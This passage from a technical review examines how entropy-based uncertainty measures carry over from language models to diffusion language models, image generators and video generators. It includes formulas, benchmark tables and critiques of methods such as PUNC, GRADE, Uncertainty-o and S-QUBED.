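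Halving the scale shifts the entropy for every prompt equally, so it doesn't affect a ranking, but an uneven change of scale can reverse the order. Suppose one prompt gives a dark pixel with brightness spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and another gives a light pixel with brightness spread evenly between 0.7 and 1. Their entropies are −2.32 and −1.74 bits, so the light pixel is more uncertain. Common image formats store something close to the square root of brightness, which stretches the dark end of the scale. After taking square roots, the entropies are −1.44 and −2.62 bits, and the dark pixel is more uncertain. The choice of coordinates could therefore change an AUROC. Mei and colleagues' entropy for video embeddings is also differential, so the same caution applies to its values.

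### Image generators that write tokens

Some image generators do make discrete choices. They divide a compressed picture into a grid and represent each cell by an entry from a fixed list of visual patterns, called a codebook. A network then generates the entries one at a time, like a language model, so its probabilities and token entropies can be computed exactly. If diffusion were the only obstacle, these entropies should be as informative as those in text.

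An image generator's own probabilities mostly track visual detail. In *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mapped token entropy across generated pictures and found it low in plain areas, such as solid colors, and high in objects and textures. By this measure, a correctly drawn crowd would look more uncertain than a street the generator had wrongly left empty.

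Ma and colleagues used the entropies to control sampling. More randomness at tokens with an entropy below 2 made the pictures look better and hardly affected how well they matched the prompt. Less randomness at tokens with an entropy above 5 improved the match. They turned this into a rule that lowers the temperature as entropy rises. On a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, the rule raised the score of the generator LlamaGen from 43.5 to 48.6, but raised Lumina-mGPT's only from 79.7 to 79.8.

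*Ada-TokenCom* (2026) found a different pattern in generators that receive the name of an object category instead of a full prompt. Averaged over many pictures, entropy was lowest near the center, where the main object usually is. The category name gives the model more information about that object than about the background, so the entropies do reflect the model's information about the content. They also depend on the order in which tokens are generated, because early tokens have less context and are harder to predict.

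Some evidence links token entropy to image quality. In *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied generators based on Janus-Pro, which can write a plan in words before they generate the image tokens. They graded the pictures with a reward that combines predicted human preference, object detection and questions about the content. The reward fell as the average image-token entropy rose, and also as that entropy varied more between pictures made from the same prompt and plan. Written plans with higher entropy also led to worse pictures.

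This correlation may partly reflect the prompts. A request for many objects could raise the entropy and lower the reward, even if entropy couldn't be used to tell which pictures for that request were wrong. Showing that entropy detects errors would require comparing pictures of similar complexity. Franchi and colleagues doubt that a token-based generator's probabilities can be directly related to uncertainty about meaning, and the maps of Ma and colleagues support that doubt.

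### Language models that generate by diffusion

Conversely, some models write text by diffusion. Such a model starts with a row of mask symbols, fills in several positions at each step, and may mask uncertain ones again. It does not compute each token's probability from only the tokens to its left, and its training optimizes a bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested four such models on eight question-answering, summarization and translation datasets.

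MCNLL and CommitNLL are two replacements for the missing likelihood. MCNLL hides a random part of the finished answer and has the model compute the probabilities of the hidden tokens. If four of ten tokens are hidden, it adds up their negative log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by 10/4. Averaging over 16 random choices of tokens estimates an upper bound on the answer's negative log-likelihood. CommitNLL needs no extra runs of the model, because it takes each token's negative log-probability at the step where the model fixes that token, then averages these values over the answer.

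A model's intermediate guesses can also be compared with its final answer. If an early guess at the capital of Australia is Sydney and the final answer is Canberra, the change suggests doubt. Vazhentsev and colleagues measure the average difference in meaning between the intermediate guesses and the final answer. Their method D-CoCoA-L computes this difference within each block of text and multiplies it by CommitNLL. A second version, D-CoCoA-G, uses the whole text, a length-adjusted MCNLL and the number of steps.

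Each measure's score comes from discarding up to half of the answers, most uncertain first, and tracking the quality of the rest. This score is called the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 means the measure does no better than discarding at random and 1 means it orders the answers perfectly. The table gives averages over the eight datasets. DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, so MCNLL does not apply to it, and D-CoCoA-G uses CommitNLL instead for this model.

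| Measure | Extra samples | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| MCNLL | No | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |
| CommitNLL | No | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA-L | No | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA-G | No | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy with MCNLL | Yes | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 | – |
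| Kernel language entropy | Yes | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Perplexity here uses the probabilities from the last denoising step and performs poorly. By then the network takes most of its own answer as input, so a token may get a high probability only because it fits the rest. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because this version weights its groups by the same probabilities. Using MCNLL instead improved results with two models but worsened them with Dream. Kernel language entropy, which compares only the finished texts, did much better on three of the four models.

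Diffusion models don't provide the usual probabilities, but for text, the substitutes still give some indication of whether an answer is right. Image generators that produce tokens do provide the usual probabilities, but these mostly reflect texture and detail. The generation method determines which numbers are available, while whether they reflect meaning depends more on the type of output, because a single word often carries a fact and a patch of fur rarely does.

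The substitutes have limits. LLaDA-1.5 answers multiple-choice questions in one step, so there are no earlier guesses to compare, and the average difference scored −0.05 there. With DiffusionGemma, CommitNLL's AUROC over all the datasets was only 63.5%.

Their main advantage is speed. D-CoCoA-L added roughly a hundredth as much running time as the strongest sampling methods. For a trivia question, kernel language entropy needed about 95 trillion extra arithmetic operations, while D-CoCoA-L needed about 0.2 trillion. For a school mathematics problem, the figures were 1,870 trillion and 3.9 trillion. Adding two ordinary samples to D-CoCoA-L raised its score on LLaDA-1.5 from 0.35 to 0.38, equal to the best sampling method, and using ten brought no further gain.

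## How have the measures been adapted to images?

An image generator's own probabilities mostly reflect texture and detail, so researchers have instead compared finished images, as semantic entropy does with text. The entailment test used for text has no ready equivalent for pictures, so researchers have measured the distance between pictures, turned them into captions or embeddings, or used another model to answer questions about them.

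### Measuring the distance between pictures

The simplest adaptation is to generate two images from one prompt and measure how different they are. Franchi and colleagues call this 2XDM and took the idea from repeated sampling in language models. The more uncertain the generator is, the more the two images should differ. Two samples are too few for a useful entropy estimate, so the method uses the distance between the images as the score.

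The two distances tried were mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features that a trained vision network detects at corresponding places in the two images. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity better than mean squared error does, but it still depends on position. If a dog sits on the left in one image and on the right in the other, either distance can be large even though one caption would fit both images.

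Re-noising needs only one starting image. DDPM-OOD adds noise to the image at several levels, has the diffusion model remove it, and measures how far each reconstruction is from the original. LMD, a related method, masks parts of the image and has the model fill them in. Both methods assume that a model restores familiar content better than unfamiliar content.

Both methods were designed to test a given picture. A prompt comes with no picture, so Franchi and colleagues first generated one from the prompt and then reconstructed it. This weakens the original reasoning, because the model now reconstructs its own output. If a model that has never learned Kishida Fumio's face draws an ordinary man in a suit, it may reconstruct that man easily.

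### Comparing a caption with the prompt

Franchi and colleagues expected distances between images to fail to capture meaning, as in their zebra example. Their method, PUNC, compares text instead. The generator makes one image, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) captions it, and a program compares the caption with the prompt. A poor match counts as high uncertainty.

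The comparison uses two ratios:

recall = shared concepts / concepts in the prompt,

precision = shared concepts / concepts in the caption.

Franchi and colleagues read low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because the image and its caption will probably lack anything in the prompt that the generator has not learned. They read low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because a vague prompt makes the generator add details that the prompt doesn't specify.

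In practice, words stand in for concepts. Suppose the prompt is "a cat napping on a sofa" and the caption is "the photo shows a gray cat napping". They share the words "a", "cat" and "napping". ROUGE-1 recall is 3/6, or 50%, because the caption leaves out "on a sofa", and ROUGE-1 precision is 3/7, or 43%, partly because the caption adds a color. ROUGE-L counts only the longest series of shared words that appear in the same order. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words instead, so "couch" can match "sofa". For precision, it finds the most similar prompt word for each caption word and averages these similarities.

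PUNC measures how well one image fits the prompt, while semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. The two can give opposite results. If a generator draws Albert Einstein every time someone asks for Jeff Einstein, the samples agree and their semantic entropy is zero, but PUNC can detect the error if the image's caption names Albert. If a generator gets a prompt right only once in ten attempts and PUNC is computed on that one image, the score will suggest low uncertainty. Averaging PUNC over many images would bring it close to PROBAR, the share of samples that a judge considers adequate.

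### Unfamiliar prompts

Franchi and colleagues tested these methods on four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and SDXS. They used 20,000 detailed GPT-4 descriptions of ImageNet photographs as normal prompts. For unfamiliar subjects, they used the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT to describe real satellite images, microscope images and pictures of textures, which they expected to be rare in the generators' training data. This gave them 20,000 satellite prompts, 10,000 microscopy prompts and 5,000 texture prompts.

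The AUROC here shows how reliably unfamiliar prompts get higher uncertainty scores than normal ones. The test doesn't involve marking any image as right or wrong. The table gives averages over the four generators, but those for re-noising and masking exclude SDXS, which generates in a single step. PUNC's scores use recall and captions from Molmo, another vision-language model.

| Method | Comparison | Microscopy | Satellite | Texture |
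|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | LPIPS | 23.9% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| Two images | Pixel error | 46.6% | 38.6% | 52.4% |
| Re-noising | LPIPS | 21.7% | 82.6% | 37.7% |
| Re-noising | Pixel error | 66.3% | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| Masking | LPIPS | 22.8% | 85.4% | 41.9% |
| Masking | Pixel error | 56.2% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| PUNC | ROUGE-L | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| PUNC | BERTScore | 89.3% | 73.6% | 57.0% |

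An AUROC of 23.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that two images made from a microscopy prompt were usually more alike than two images made from a normal prompt. All four generators showed this pattern, with AUROCs between 16% and 31%. The text method assumes the opposite, that a model's answers vary more when it lacks knowledge.

One possible explanation is that a generator produces a stock picture when it has learned little about a subject. Another is that microscope images are evenly patterned, so two fields of purple cells have similar features at almost every point, while dogs may be in different places in two photographs. Pixel error gave 46.6% on the same task, so the choice of distance accounts for at least part of the effect. Measuring LPIPS between pairs of real microscope images would help distinguish these explanations.

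Reversing the score would raise the two-image result on microscopy to 76.1%, but this is not a general solution. Masking with LPIPS gets 22.8% on microscopy and 85.4% on satellite images, so a user would need to know the subject of the prompt before deciding whether to reverse the score.

PUNC was clearly better on microscopy. On textures, re-noising with pixel error reached 72.6%, while PUNC averaged 57.0%, with 84% for PixArt-Σ and 46% to 51% for the other three generators. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the generators may have seen texture images in training. If so, a good measure of missing knowledge should score near 50% on these prompts, and the higher score for re-noising could simply mean that flat patterns are harder to reconstruct pixel by pixel than ordinary scenes.

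The wording of the prompts may also have helped PUNC. One satellite prompt from LLaVA-NeXT mentions "the image you've provided" and says the image lacks clear features for a detailed analysis. No generator can draw these remarks, and a captioner is unlikely to repeat them, so recall falls whether or not the generator can draw satellite images accurately. GPT-4's descriptions of ImageNet photographs may contain fewer such remarks. Using one model to write both sets of prompts would remove some of this difference.

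The choice of captioner also made a large difference. With the same generators, on microscopy prompts with ROUGE-L, PUNC scored 90.8% with Molmo, 69.0% with LLaVA-NeXT and 47.0% with Llama 3.2 Vision. A captioner can also lack the knowledge that PUNC is supposed to test. In a separate check on real photographs, Molmo recognized Kishida Fumio only 33% of the time, so a correct picture of him could easily get low recall.

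### Vague prompts or short prompts?

Another set contained 2,000 vague prompts of the form "An image of ...", ending in the name of an ImageNet category. PUNC's precision, measured by word overlap, separated them from the normal prompts with an AUROC of 100.0%. Pixel error between two images, the best of the picture distances, scored 58.7%. But when BERTScore replaced word overlap, PUNC's AUROC fell to 59.0%.

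Prompt length can explain the near-perfect result. "An image of goldfish" has four words, while one of Molmo's published captions has 54. Even if a caption of that length contains all four words, precision cannot exceed 4/54, or 7%, however well the generator draws the goldfish. A 50-word prompt that shares 20 words with the caption has a precision of 37%. Counting the words in each prompt would probably separate the two sets about as well, without generating an image.

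Prompt length is relevant because short prompts usually leave more of the image unspecified than long ones. But the short prompt "a red square" is quite specific, and it would still count as vague under the word-overlap score. A fairer test would compare vague and specific prompts of the same length.

The contrast with BERTScore is less informative than it seems because the 59.0% may be a copying error. The published BERTScore precision results for Molmo and Llama are identical for every generator in all four prompt sets that test precision. With captions from LLaVA-NeXT, BERTScore reached 99.0% on the vague prompts. BERTScore doesn't have word overlap's strict ceiling, but a long caption still contains many words with no close match in a four-word prompt, which lowers its average. The LLaVA-NeXT result is therefore also consistent with an effect of caption length.

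Franchi and colleagues also damaged the normal prompts, first by adding spelling and grammar mistakes and then by removing half the words as well. BERTScore had an AUROC of about 74% at both levels, and they recommend it for such prompts because it tolerates misspellings. But this result comes from the same duplicated rows, and with LLaVA-NeXT the scores were only 40% and 43%. Removing half the words should have lowered precision and raised the AUROC, but ROUGE-L with Molmo scored 34% at both levels, so length cannot fully explain the results. It is unclear why removing so many words made almost no difference to the scores.

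On another 1,000 prompts, which an automated attack had altered to mislead a generator, PUNC scored about 67% with word overlap and 66% with BERTScore. The picture distances scored between 42% and 55%. PUNC still did better than the picture distances, but by much less than on the vague prompts.

### Changing the parameters and keeping the noise

Jazbec and colleagues regenerate an image from the same noise with slightly different parameters, which they draw from a distribution over parameter settings. Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, so they use a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values. The distribution is narrow where a small change in a parameter raises the training loss steeply, because the data determine that parameter closely, and wider where the loss is almost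 flat.

They varied only the last layer of the network. In ADM, one of the two diffusion models in their main test, this layer has about 14,000 of the 421 million parameters. If vⱼ is the variance of coordinate j across the CLIP embeddings of five images, each made with a different draw of the parameters, the entropy of the bell-shaped distribution fitted to them is

u = ½ Σ ln(2πe(vⱼ + σ²)), summed over the coordinates.

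The small constant σ = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when all five images agree. If σ is negligible, halving the spread in one coordinate lowers u by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Like other differential entropies, u can be negative. Its averages for ImageNet categories ranged from about −900 to −500.

The method depends on the same noise giving the same image when nothing else changes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) warns that this can fail on graphics processors, where changing the number of images in a batch may change the output. This would add spread unrelated to the parameters. *EMoE* (2025) also fixes the starting noise, but instead of redrawing parameters, it compares expert sub-networks inside a text-to-image model.

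Jazbec and colleagues' filtering test, which kept the 10,000 least uncertain of 12,000 images, used models that take an ImageNet category instead of a written prompt. The table gives the results for UViT, the other diffusion model. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the distributions of generated and real image embeddings, and a lower score is better. Precision and recall are defined differently here than in PUNC. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real images in the embedding space, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones.

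| Images kept by | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Sensitivity to added noise | 9.20 | 61.8% | 73.5% |
| Jazbec and colleagues | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% |

BayesDiff also uses a Laplace approximation of the last layer, but it draws new parameters at every denoising step and measures uncertainty in the pixels. It barely improved on random choice. The realism and rarity scores measure how close an image is to a set of real ones, rather than estimating uncertainty. They gave better precision than Jazbec and colleagues' method but lost more variety. On ADM, the realism score also had a better FID (9.76 compared with 10.14). Combining uncertainty with realism lowered the FID on UViT to 7.60, so the uncertainty score must contain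 some information that closeness to real images does not.

Recall drops because some categories produce more uncertain images than others, so a filter with one threshold for all categories removes more images from the difficult ones. Averaging the score within a category gives an uncertainty for the category itself, which is closer to what PUNC is meant to measure for a prompt.

Jazbec and colleagues then replaced the CLIP embeddings with pixels, changing nothing else in the method. The images with the highest uncertainty now mostly had cluttered backgrounds, and those with the lowest had plain ones. BayesDiff had the same problem, and its most uncertain images included a good picture of a dog. A small change in the parameters can move thousands of leaves or blades of grass slightly, which adds up to a large pixel difference without changing the subject. Jazbec and colleagues judged the pixel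 version by eye and gave no FID for it. They measured FID for a filter based on the model's likelihood, which also favored simple images with clean backgrounds. On ADM, this filter gave an FID of 11.86, worse than the 11.31 from choosing images at random.

The method therefore depends heavily on CLIP, as the text methods depend on the entailment model. This also limits it to natural images, for which CLIP's embeddings are informative. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that such methods usually can't be applied directly to diffusion models that generate text, because the intermediate states of those models are discrete tokens.

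### Asking the same question about many images

The closest counterpart of semantic entropy for images is the entropy of the answers to one question, asked about every sampled image. If the question is "What shape is the cookie?", images of round cookies form one group and images of square cookies another. Each image gets one answer, so the groups do not depend on the order of the samples, whereas groups formed by entailment can. The question also determines which differences count, so two images of round cookies on different plates are equivalent for this question but not for one about the plate.

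Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models*, took the name and method of semantic entropy from work on language models. They generated 500 images for each of 51 prompts about people and used a visual question-answering model to record each person's apparent gender, race and age. They then computed the semantic entropy of each attribute and treated a low value as a sign of bias. For gender, the threshold was 0.8, which in bits corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. By this standard, SDXL showed a gender bias on 51% of the prompts.

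Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, extended the approach to 100 everyday concepts. GPT-4o proposed about four questions per concept and a list of possible answers to each. It also wrote six prompts per concept that left those attributes open, three with common settings, such as a cookie at Christmas, and three with unusual ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. Each generator made 100 images per prompt, and GPT-4o answered the questions about every image. The score for a question is

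Ĥ = H / log₂ k,

where H is the entropy of the answers in bits and k is the number of possible answers. A score of 0 means that all the images gave the same answer, and 1 means that all the answers were equally common.

For example, suppose 98% of the cookies are round and 2% are square. The entropy is 0.14 bits, so a list of four shapes gives a score of 0.07, while a list of eight gives 0.05 for the same images. Scores for different questions are therefore comparable only if the lists are equally complete.

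Rassin and colleagues tested 12 generators from the Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd and FLUX families. Average diversity scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 over all six prompts, and from 0.32 to 0.54 within single prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" because almost every image showed a white princess with a dress and a tiara. Larger models tended to produce less diverse images, with a correlation of −0.7 between size and score, although the models also differed in design and training data. More recently, *ACVA-Bench* (2026) found repeated motifs in images from GPT-Image-2. All three of its images for "marriage" used wedding rings and hearts, and its images for "freedom" used open arms or released birds.

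The formula is almost the same as in text, but the interpretation is different. Low entropy is reassuring when a model answers a trivia question, but Rassin and colleagues treat it as a lack of diversity in images. They also discard images that don't show the concept or that match no answer on the list. In a sample of 1,000 images, 115 fit this description, and in 92 of these the generator had failed to draw the requested object. Their score therefore measures variety among mostly successful images and leaves out many of the failures that an uncertainty measure should detect. The share of discarded images would be a better warning sign than the entropy of the rest.

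Low entropy can come from the training data, so it does not show that a prompt has only one good answer. Rassin and colleagues examined training images whose captions mention an object without specifying the attribute, such as a yellow banana captioned "banana". These images had an average score of 0.64. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 received the same captions, its images scored 0.62, and the frequencies of the individual answers correlated at 0.88 with those in the training images. A generator can thus accurately reproduce a narrow distribution, whether that means yellow bananas or only white princesses.

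Asking about each attribute separately can also miss how attributes go together. Suppose half of a model's cakes are round and half square, and half are chocolate and half vanilla. The answers to each question have an entropy of 1 bit. If every round cake is chocolate and every square cake vanilla, there are two kinds of cake and the joint entropy is 1 bit. If shape and flavor vary independently, there are four kinds and the joint entropy is 2 bits. The average entropy across the two questions is 1 bit in both cases.

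Question-based measures depend on asking the right questions. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a case where OpenBias, an earlier system that also uses a language model to propose questions, failed to do this. For a prompt about a person wearing purple and black striped socks, it asked only whether the socks were purple or black, and so missed what the images had in common. Encoder-based measures need no questions, but they can miss a detail that a question would catch. Rassin and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical pictures of a bottle in different colors, which these measures treat as very similar.

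The answers also have to be reliable. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters on 90.2% of 1,000 images. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from images that are hard to read. Chen and colleagues measured this difficulty by asking their model several times what the person in an image was doing and computing the semantic entropy of the answers. This entropy measures the question-answering model's uncertainty about one image, not the generator's uncertainty about the prompt.

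They counted an image as showing an action only if this entropy was at most 0.8 and the most common answer matched the prompt. Of SDXL's images of dancing, 68.8% passed this test, while 98.2% passed when the model only had to answer yes or no to whether the person was dancing. Human judges accepted 99.0% of the images when they looked only for the action, and 64.2% when they also rejected badly drawn people. Disagreement among the answers may therefore reveal defects that a yes-or-no question misses.

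*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that repeating a question about an unchanged image can understate the uncertainty. If the model's image encoder too strongly favors one interpretation of an ambiguous picture, every answer starts from that interpretation. The paper's method makes small changes to the image before repeating the question, then groups the answers by meaning.

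## How has entropy been carried over to video?

Two methods from 2025 estimate an entropy for video generators after converting the videos into a form that is easier to compare. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each video into a caption, groups the captions by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. S-QUBED (Mei and colleagues, 2025) turns each video into an embedding, fits a smooth distribution to the embeddings and computes its entropy.

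### Entropy over captions

Uncertainty-o first rewords the prompt, using either a language model or simple rules such as swapping words, and later versions depart further from the original. The generator makes outputs from these versions, five by default. OneLLM-7B, a language model that also takes images, video and sound as input, writes a short caption for each output. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, compares the captions in pairs and groups those that mean the same. The score is the count-based semantic entropy of these groups divided by ln N, its maximum for N outputs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

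Suppose a model generates five clips for "a cat doing something", and the captions describe a cat jumping in three clips, eating in one and washing in one. The entropy is 0.95 nats and the score is 0.59. Five clips allow only seven combinations of group sizes, so the score has only seven possible values and many prompts will tie.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having a model compare two outputs without captions. The models available to them performed poorly at this, and many could not take two such inputs at once. Comparing captions avoids both problems but loses detail. If a cat jumps onto a shelf in one clip and passes through the shelf in another, both clips may get the caption "a cat jumps onto a shelf".

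The prompts for the main test were captions of real images from Flickr and real videos from the MSR-VTT collection. Each generator made one output from each original prompt, with settings that kept random variation low. Zhang and colleagues marked this output as right or wrong by comparing it with the ground truth, then checked whether wrong outputs had higher uncertainty scores. They compared their method with semantic entropy and with GAVIE, in which a model grades the outputs.

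| Method | Images, AUROC | Video, AUROC | Images, ECE | Video, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVIE | 52.3% | 51.6% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 50.8% | 54.7% | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| Uncertainty-o | 59.5% | 61.1% | 8.3% | 15.5% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are right, so it measures calibration in value. A useless score can still have a low ECE. For example, a method that gave every output the overall error rate as its uncertainty would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%.

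Plain semantic entropy was close to guessing for both images and video. Since Zhang and colleagues gave it the same captioning and grouping steps, the gain over it of 8.7 points on images and 6.4 on video presumably comes from rewording the prompts. Rewording may change the output more when the generator interprets the request poorly. But swapping words can also change what a prompt means, especially when it describes several objects, and such prompts are probably harder to generate correctly. The score could therefore reflect the complexity of the prompt.

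Zhang and colleagues also tested cycle consistency on the Flickr prompts. This method usually captions an image and compares the caption with the prompt, much as PUNC does. Cycle consistency reached an AUROC of 57.7%, less than two points below Uncertainty-o, so most of Uncertainty-o's improvement over guessing could be achieved without measuring disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues do not give the rule for deciding that a video was wrong, so it is hard to tell which errors these figures refer to. Another of their metrics gives a rough idea of how strict the rule was. It is the average accuracy of the remaining outputs as more and more of the uncertain ones are discarded, and for a score that is close to guessing, it should be near the overall accuracy. For GAVIE and semantic entropy it was 68% and 70% on images, but only 24% and 31% on video, so the rule seems to have counted most of the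 videos as wrong.

The generators are also old. The image model was Stable Diffusion, from 2022, and the video model was VideoFusion, from 2023. Newer models follow prompts more closely, and a short caption may leave out the errors they still make.

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that the difference between two outputs is proportional to the square root of Var(θ | x), the uncertainty about the model's parameters θ given the prompt x. However, the proof assumes a separate random draw of the parameters for each version of the prompt, while the experiments keep the parameters fixed and change only the wording and the noise. The proof therefore doesn't show that the score measures epistemic uncertainty.

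### A bell curve over directions

S-QUBED also begins with a language model, but uses it to write ten more specific prompts that are consistent with the original. For "a cat doing something", one might describe a cat licking its paws before it turns to the camera and meows. Mei and colleagues point out that leading video systems already expand users' prompts in this way. The video generator then makes ten videos from each expanded prompt, or 100 in all, and an encoder called S3D turns each video into an embedding.

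After scaling to length 1, the embeddings are points on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. Mei and colleagues describe the ten videos from each fuller prompt with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is a bell curve for directions. Its density at a direction z is

f(z) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·z), where C(κ) = κ^(n/2 − 1) / ((2π)^(n/2) I_(n/2 − 1)(κ)).

Here n is the number of dimensions, μ is the mean direction, and μ·z is the cosine of the angle between μ and z. The concentration κ determines how quickly the density falls off away from μ. The factor C(κ) makes the total probability equal 1, and I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, which software can evaluate numerically. Sra (2016) explains in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* that all directions are equally likely when κ is 0, and that the distribution shrinks towards a single point as κ grows. Sra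 also notes that no other distribution on the sphere with the same average vector has higher entropy.

The entropy of the fitted distribution is

h = −ln C(κ) − κA(κ), where A(κ) = I_(n/2)(κ) / I_(n/2 − 1)(κ).

A(κ) is the average cosine between a random draw and the mean direction. In three dimensions, C(κ) simplifies to κ / (4π sinh κ). The entropy is then 2.53 nats at κ = 0, 0.54 at κ = 10 and −1.77 at κ = 100. It can be negative because it is a differential entropy.

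S-QUBED applies the same formula to the embeddings of the ten fuller prompts. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the fuller prompts plus the average entropy of the videos made from each one. Mei and colleagues interpret the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty.

### What the fitted entropy measures

The fit uses very little information about the videos. Let R be the length of the average of the N embeddings. It is 1 if they all point the same way and small if they mostly cancel out. The best-fitting κ is the one for which A(κ) = R, and Sra gives a close approximation:

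κ ≈ R(n − R²) / (1 − R²).

R can in turn be written in terms of ordinary cosine similarity. Squaring the sum of N vectors of length 1 gives N products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of two different vectors, each equal to their cosine. If c is the average cosine over all pairs of different videos, dividing by N² gives

R² = (1 + (N − 1)c) / N.

A higher average cosine similarity means a larger R, a larger κ and a lower entropy. With a fixed encoder and a fixed number of videos, the fitted entropy is therefore just the average cosine similarity on another scale. Ranking prompts by the entropy of one set of videos each gives the same order, and the same AUROC, as ranking them by average cosine distance. The table shows the conversion for ten videos in three dimensions.

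| Average cosine | R | κ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 3.9 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 10.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 43.9 | −0.94 |

The value of κ means little without the number of dimensions. For ten vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0, Sra's approximation gives a κ of about 1.0 in three dimensions and about 180 in 512 dimensions. In three dimensions, a κ of 180 would mean almost perfect agreement.

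The average cosine also doesn't show whether the clips fall into groups. Suppose five identical clips show a cat jumping, five identical clips show a cat eating, and the embeddings of the two scenes are at right angles. The average cosine is 20/45, or about 0.44. Ten clips that all differ, with that same cosine between every pair, would get the same fitted entropy. An entropy over groups would be ln 2 (0.69 nats) in the first case and ln 10 (2.30 nats) in the second, if every clip in the second counted as a separate meaning. S-QUBED is less exposed to this problem than a single fit would be, because each fuller prompt should describe just one scene.

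S-QUBED's total differs from an average cosine for three reasons. First, it averages entropies over the fuller prompts, and entropy falls faster and faster as the cosine approaches 1. In the three-dimensional example, two fuller prompts with average cosines of 0.5 and 0.95 have a mean entropy of 0.27 nats, while two with the same mean cosine but 0.725 each have a mean entropy of 0.82 nats. A fuller prompt that produces nearly identical videos can therefore lower the total.

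Another difference comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. Mei and colleagues apply it to the embeddings of the fuller prompts to avoid numerical problems in high dimensions. The entropy then depends on the cosines between the reduced vectors, which can differ greatly from the original ones. PCA normally first subtracts the average vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Fitting PCA to the ten fuller prompts alone would therefore remove what they have in common, which is what κ should measure, while fitting it to the prompts of many tasks would remove only what all the tasks share.

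Finally, the total adds two entropies from spaces that may have different numbers of dimensions. When vectors are tightly concentrated, doubling the concentration parameter κ lowers the entropy by about 0.69 nats in three dimensions and 6.9 nats in 21 dimensions. The entropy from the space with more dimensions can therefore dominate the ranking. Strictly, the sum is the joint entropy of the fuller prompt and the video, not the entropy of the video alone.

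### Testing the total against real videos

Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from Nvidia that makes an image from the prompt and then animates it. The prompts came from Panda-70M and VidGen-1M, two large collections of captioned real videos. The experiments produced about 40,000 videos, 100 for each of about 400 tasks. They measured accuracy on each task as the average CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real video paired with the prompt.

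The relation between uncertainty and accuracy was measured with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of task pairs that uncertainty and accuracy order the same way, minus the share they order in opposite ways. A useful uncertainty score should have a negative τ, because more uncertain tasks should be less accurate. This tests whether the scores rank the tasks correctly, not whether their values are calibrated.

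On Panda-70M, the correlation was negative and significant (p = 0.001). On VidGen-1M, it was also negative but not significant at the usual 95% level (p = 0.101). VidGen-1M's prompts are more uniformly detailed, which may leave less difference in uncertainty to detect.

Mei and colleagues report these significance levels but not τ itself. A significance level depends on the number of tasks as well as the strength of the relation, so a weak correlation can be highly significant. If each test was two-sided and used 200 tasks, the p-values correspond to a τ of about −0.16 on Panda-70M and −0.08 on VidGen-1M. The more uncertain of two tasks from the same dataset would then have the lower accuracy about 58% of the time on Panda-70M and 54% on VidGen-1M. If the tests used more tasks, the correlations were weaker.

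Mei and colleagues chose CLIP similarity as the measure of accuracy based on only ten tasks from Panda-70M. They had people rank the tasks by the vagueness of their prompts, then compared this ranking with four measures of similarity to the real video: CLIP, LPIPS and two pixel-based measures. Only CLIP had a significant negative correlation with vagueness, at the 99% level. With ten tasks, this requires the two rankings to disagree on about 37 of the 45 pairs of tasks, so the correlation in this sample was strong. But a moderate correlation would not have been significant with so few tasks, so the test gives little reason to dismiss the other measures.

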